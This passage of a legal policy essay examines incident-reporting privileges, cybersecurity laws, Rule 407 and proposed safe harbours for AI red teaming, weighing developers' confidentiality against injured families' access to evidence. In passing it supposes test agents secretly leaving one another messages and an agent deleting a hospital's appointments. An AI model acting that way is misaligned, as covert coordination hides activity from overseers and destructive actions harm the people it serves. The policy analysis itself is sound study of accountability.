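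The system has received more than two million reports, and its analysts regularly send warnings about dangerous procedures or equipment. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and nobody can say how much of the added safety is due to the reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often a mistake happens.

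Airlines run similar programmes, but their reports are less certain to be protected. In 1997, a federal court recognised a limited privilege for one airline's reports after a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008, another federal court refused to recognise one for Comair's reports after a crash in Kentucky. The most effective protection has been to keep the sender anonymous, which does not depend on a court recognising a privilege.

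An AI tester could send a neutral body the same kind of report, but anonymity would be harder to preserve because thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, while only a few companies train the most capable models. A report that 1,200 test agents had found a way to leave one another messages would identify the developer almost at once.

### The cybersecurity laws of 2015 and 2022

Under the 2015 law, a company can share a technical warning, such as the address of a computer that intruders are using, with the federal government without losing any privilege over it. The company also gets some protection against lawsuits for sharing. To qualify, it must remove personal information and generally send the warning through a particular Department of Homeland Security process.

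Schwarcz and colleagues doubted in 2023 that these conditions made sharing worthwhile. According to the department's inspector general, the number of warnings in its automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a large contributor stopped taking part. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it temporarily, so companies could not count on the protection continuing.

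The 2022 law instead requires companies in fields such as energy, finance and health care to report serious incidents. It protects the report from use in court, along with drafts and notes written only to prepare it. The agency in charge missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules, so experience with the law is limited.

Neither law helps with the problem Schwarcz and colleagues found in their interviews, because both protect what a company sends to the government, and a company that told its investigators not to write a report has little to send. The laws also don't protect findings that a company shares with an insurer, a supplier or an independent evaluator.

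### Repairs after an injury

Rule 407 deals with the fear that fixing a product will look like an admission of fault. If a developer adds a suicide filter after a user dies, the user's family generally cannot tell the jury about the filter to prove that the developer was negligent or the chatbot defective. They can mention it for other reasons, such as to rebut the developer's claim that no filter was possible.

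The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit, so if a second user is hurt once the filter is in place, that user's lawyer can present the filter as proof that the developer knew of the danger. Many courts also hold that the rule covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it. Hester concludes that the rule would not protect most environmental audits, because companies conduct most of them before anyone has been harmed. The same is true of red teaming before a release.

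Nobody seems to know whether the rule leads companies to make more repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version of the rule to strict liability claims, which can hold a company liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The judges thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep one jury from hearing about the repair. The developer of a chatbot with millions of users has the same reason to fix defects, whatever the rules of evidence are.

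### A privilege for the aftermath of a break-in

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a Cyber-Incident Response Privilege to solve the problems they found. A break-in would trigger it, whether or not the company hired a lawyer. It would cover the investigators' reports and messages among the company's technical staff. The company could show this material to insurers, regulators, auditors and suppliers without losing protection. Investigators could then write a full report, recommend all nine fixes and send it to everyone who needed it. They also suggest a rule like Rule 407, to keep juries from treating improvements after a break-in as proof that the earlier security was inadequate.

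On its own, this would make it harder to hold careless companies accountable, so the proposal pairs it with a duty to produce evidence. A modest version would extend the reporting duty in the 2022 law to all severe incidents. But the company would still choose what to investigate, and nobody could recover data it had failed to collect. A more ambitious version would require companies to preserve server logs, disk images and other raw evidence through a separate process, and to give them to plaintiffs in discovery. Many plaintiffs cannot afford an expert to interpret raw data, so automated tools might also turn some of it into basic reports.

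Earlier proposals, from the law professor Jeff Kosseff and the Sedona Conference, would also have protected security work done before a break-in. Schwarcz and colleagues leave this work out, mainly because their interviews gave them too little evidence that companies were avoiding it and because a privilege would hide how careful a company was before the attack, which is what plaintiffs most need to know. Companies might also bring consultants into routine tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, to make the results confidential. The Sedona Conference acknowledged that its proposal rested on a "contestable assumption" about deterrence.

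For AI, the design would work best after an identifiable accident. If an agent deleted a hospital's appointments, the developer would have to preserve the agent's records, and the hospital could obtain them. The engineers' discussion of the cause would stay confidential, but they could share it with the people training the next model.

The start and end of an AI incident are harder to identify than those of a break-in. A chatbot may give bad advice in thousands of conversations over a year. A developer facing lawsuits over one model could describe every test of the next model as part of its response to problems with the first. Protecting such tests would bring back the privilege for routine work that Schwarcz and colleagues rejected, so a law would have to limit protection to investigations of a particular event.

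### Safe harbours for AI

A safe harbour is a promise that someone who follows certain rules will not face a penalty or lawsuit. The best-known AI safe harbour proposals protect outside researchers, but the name can mislead because proposals differ on who receives the promise.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to protect independent researchers who test released systems in good faith. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting faults, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for sending the forbidden prompts that such tests require. Universities or nonprofits could decide who qualifies, or companies could offer a proper appeal against suspension.

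Longpre et al. rely on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so they cannot say how much research the threat of suspension has prevented. They report that some researchers choose milder attacks or less sensitive subjects to avoid trouble. A company's terms of service can apparently narrow an outside researcher's threat model, much as its lawyers can narrow a red team's.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditors as well as researchers, provided that auditors follow established good practice. They add that the protection should avoid "a liability gap", in which injured people have nobody to sue.

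The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers themselves immunity from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical information about each model and keep it up to date. This would reward openness instead of secrecy, but the immunity would not apply when a teenager talks to a chatbot at home.

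| Proposal | Whom it protects | What happens to the developer's own findings |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Independent researchers testing released systems | Nothing changes |
| Brundage and colleagues | Good-faith researchers and auditors | No new privilege |
| RISE Act | Developers, from some lawsuits | Some must become public in return |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, if adapted to AI | Companies investigating an incident | Analysis after an incident is confidential, but raw evidence is not |
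| Casper and colleagues | Whistleblowers, but not developers | More must be written down and shown to officials |

None of these would keep a developer's routine pre-release results from a plaintiff. The safe harbours could still reduce the damage when a company avoids testing, because an outsider may run the test instead. But outsiders can test only the systems they can access, usually after the public has started using them.

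### What injured people would lose

Any new privilege denies evidence to people who have already been hurt to prevent injuries to others. A family whose son died after talking to a chatbot gains nothing from the developer's franker internal discussions, and may lose its case without access to them. A plaintiff's lawyer is sometimes the person who discovers what went wrong, as in the case against GM.

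Supporters of a privilege reply that the family would lose less than it seems. If fear of lawsuits stops a company from writing a report, the family has no report to demand, and a privilege would give the engineers one without taking anything from the family. This argument is persuasive for investigations after a break-in, where lawyers admitted that they had stopped asking for reports. It is much less persuasive for tests before a release, because developers already run many of them without a reliable privilege, so protecting them would mostly hide documents that exist now.

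The other reply is that plaintiffs would still have access to the facts, because they could question engineers, obtain ordinary records and test the model themselves. But a family that receives 40,000 transcripts instead of a two-page explanation would need an expert to interpret them. The duty to preserve and explain evidence is therefore an essential part of the proposal by Schwarcz and colleagues. Lawmakers who passed the privilege first and left the duty for later would protect companies before ensuring that families get the evidence and explanations they need.
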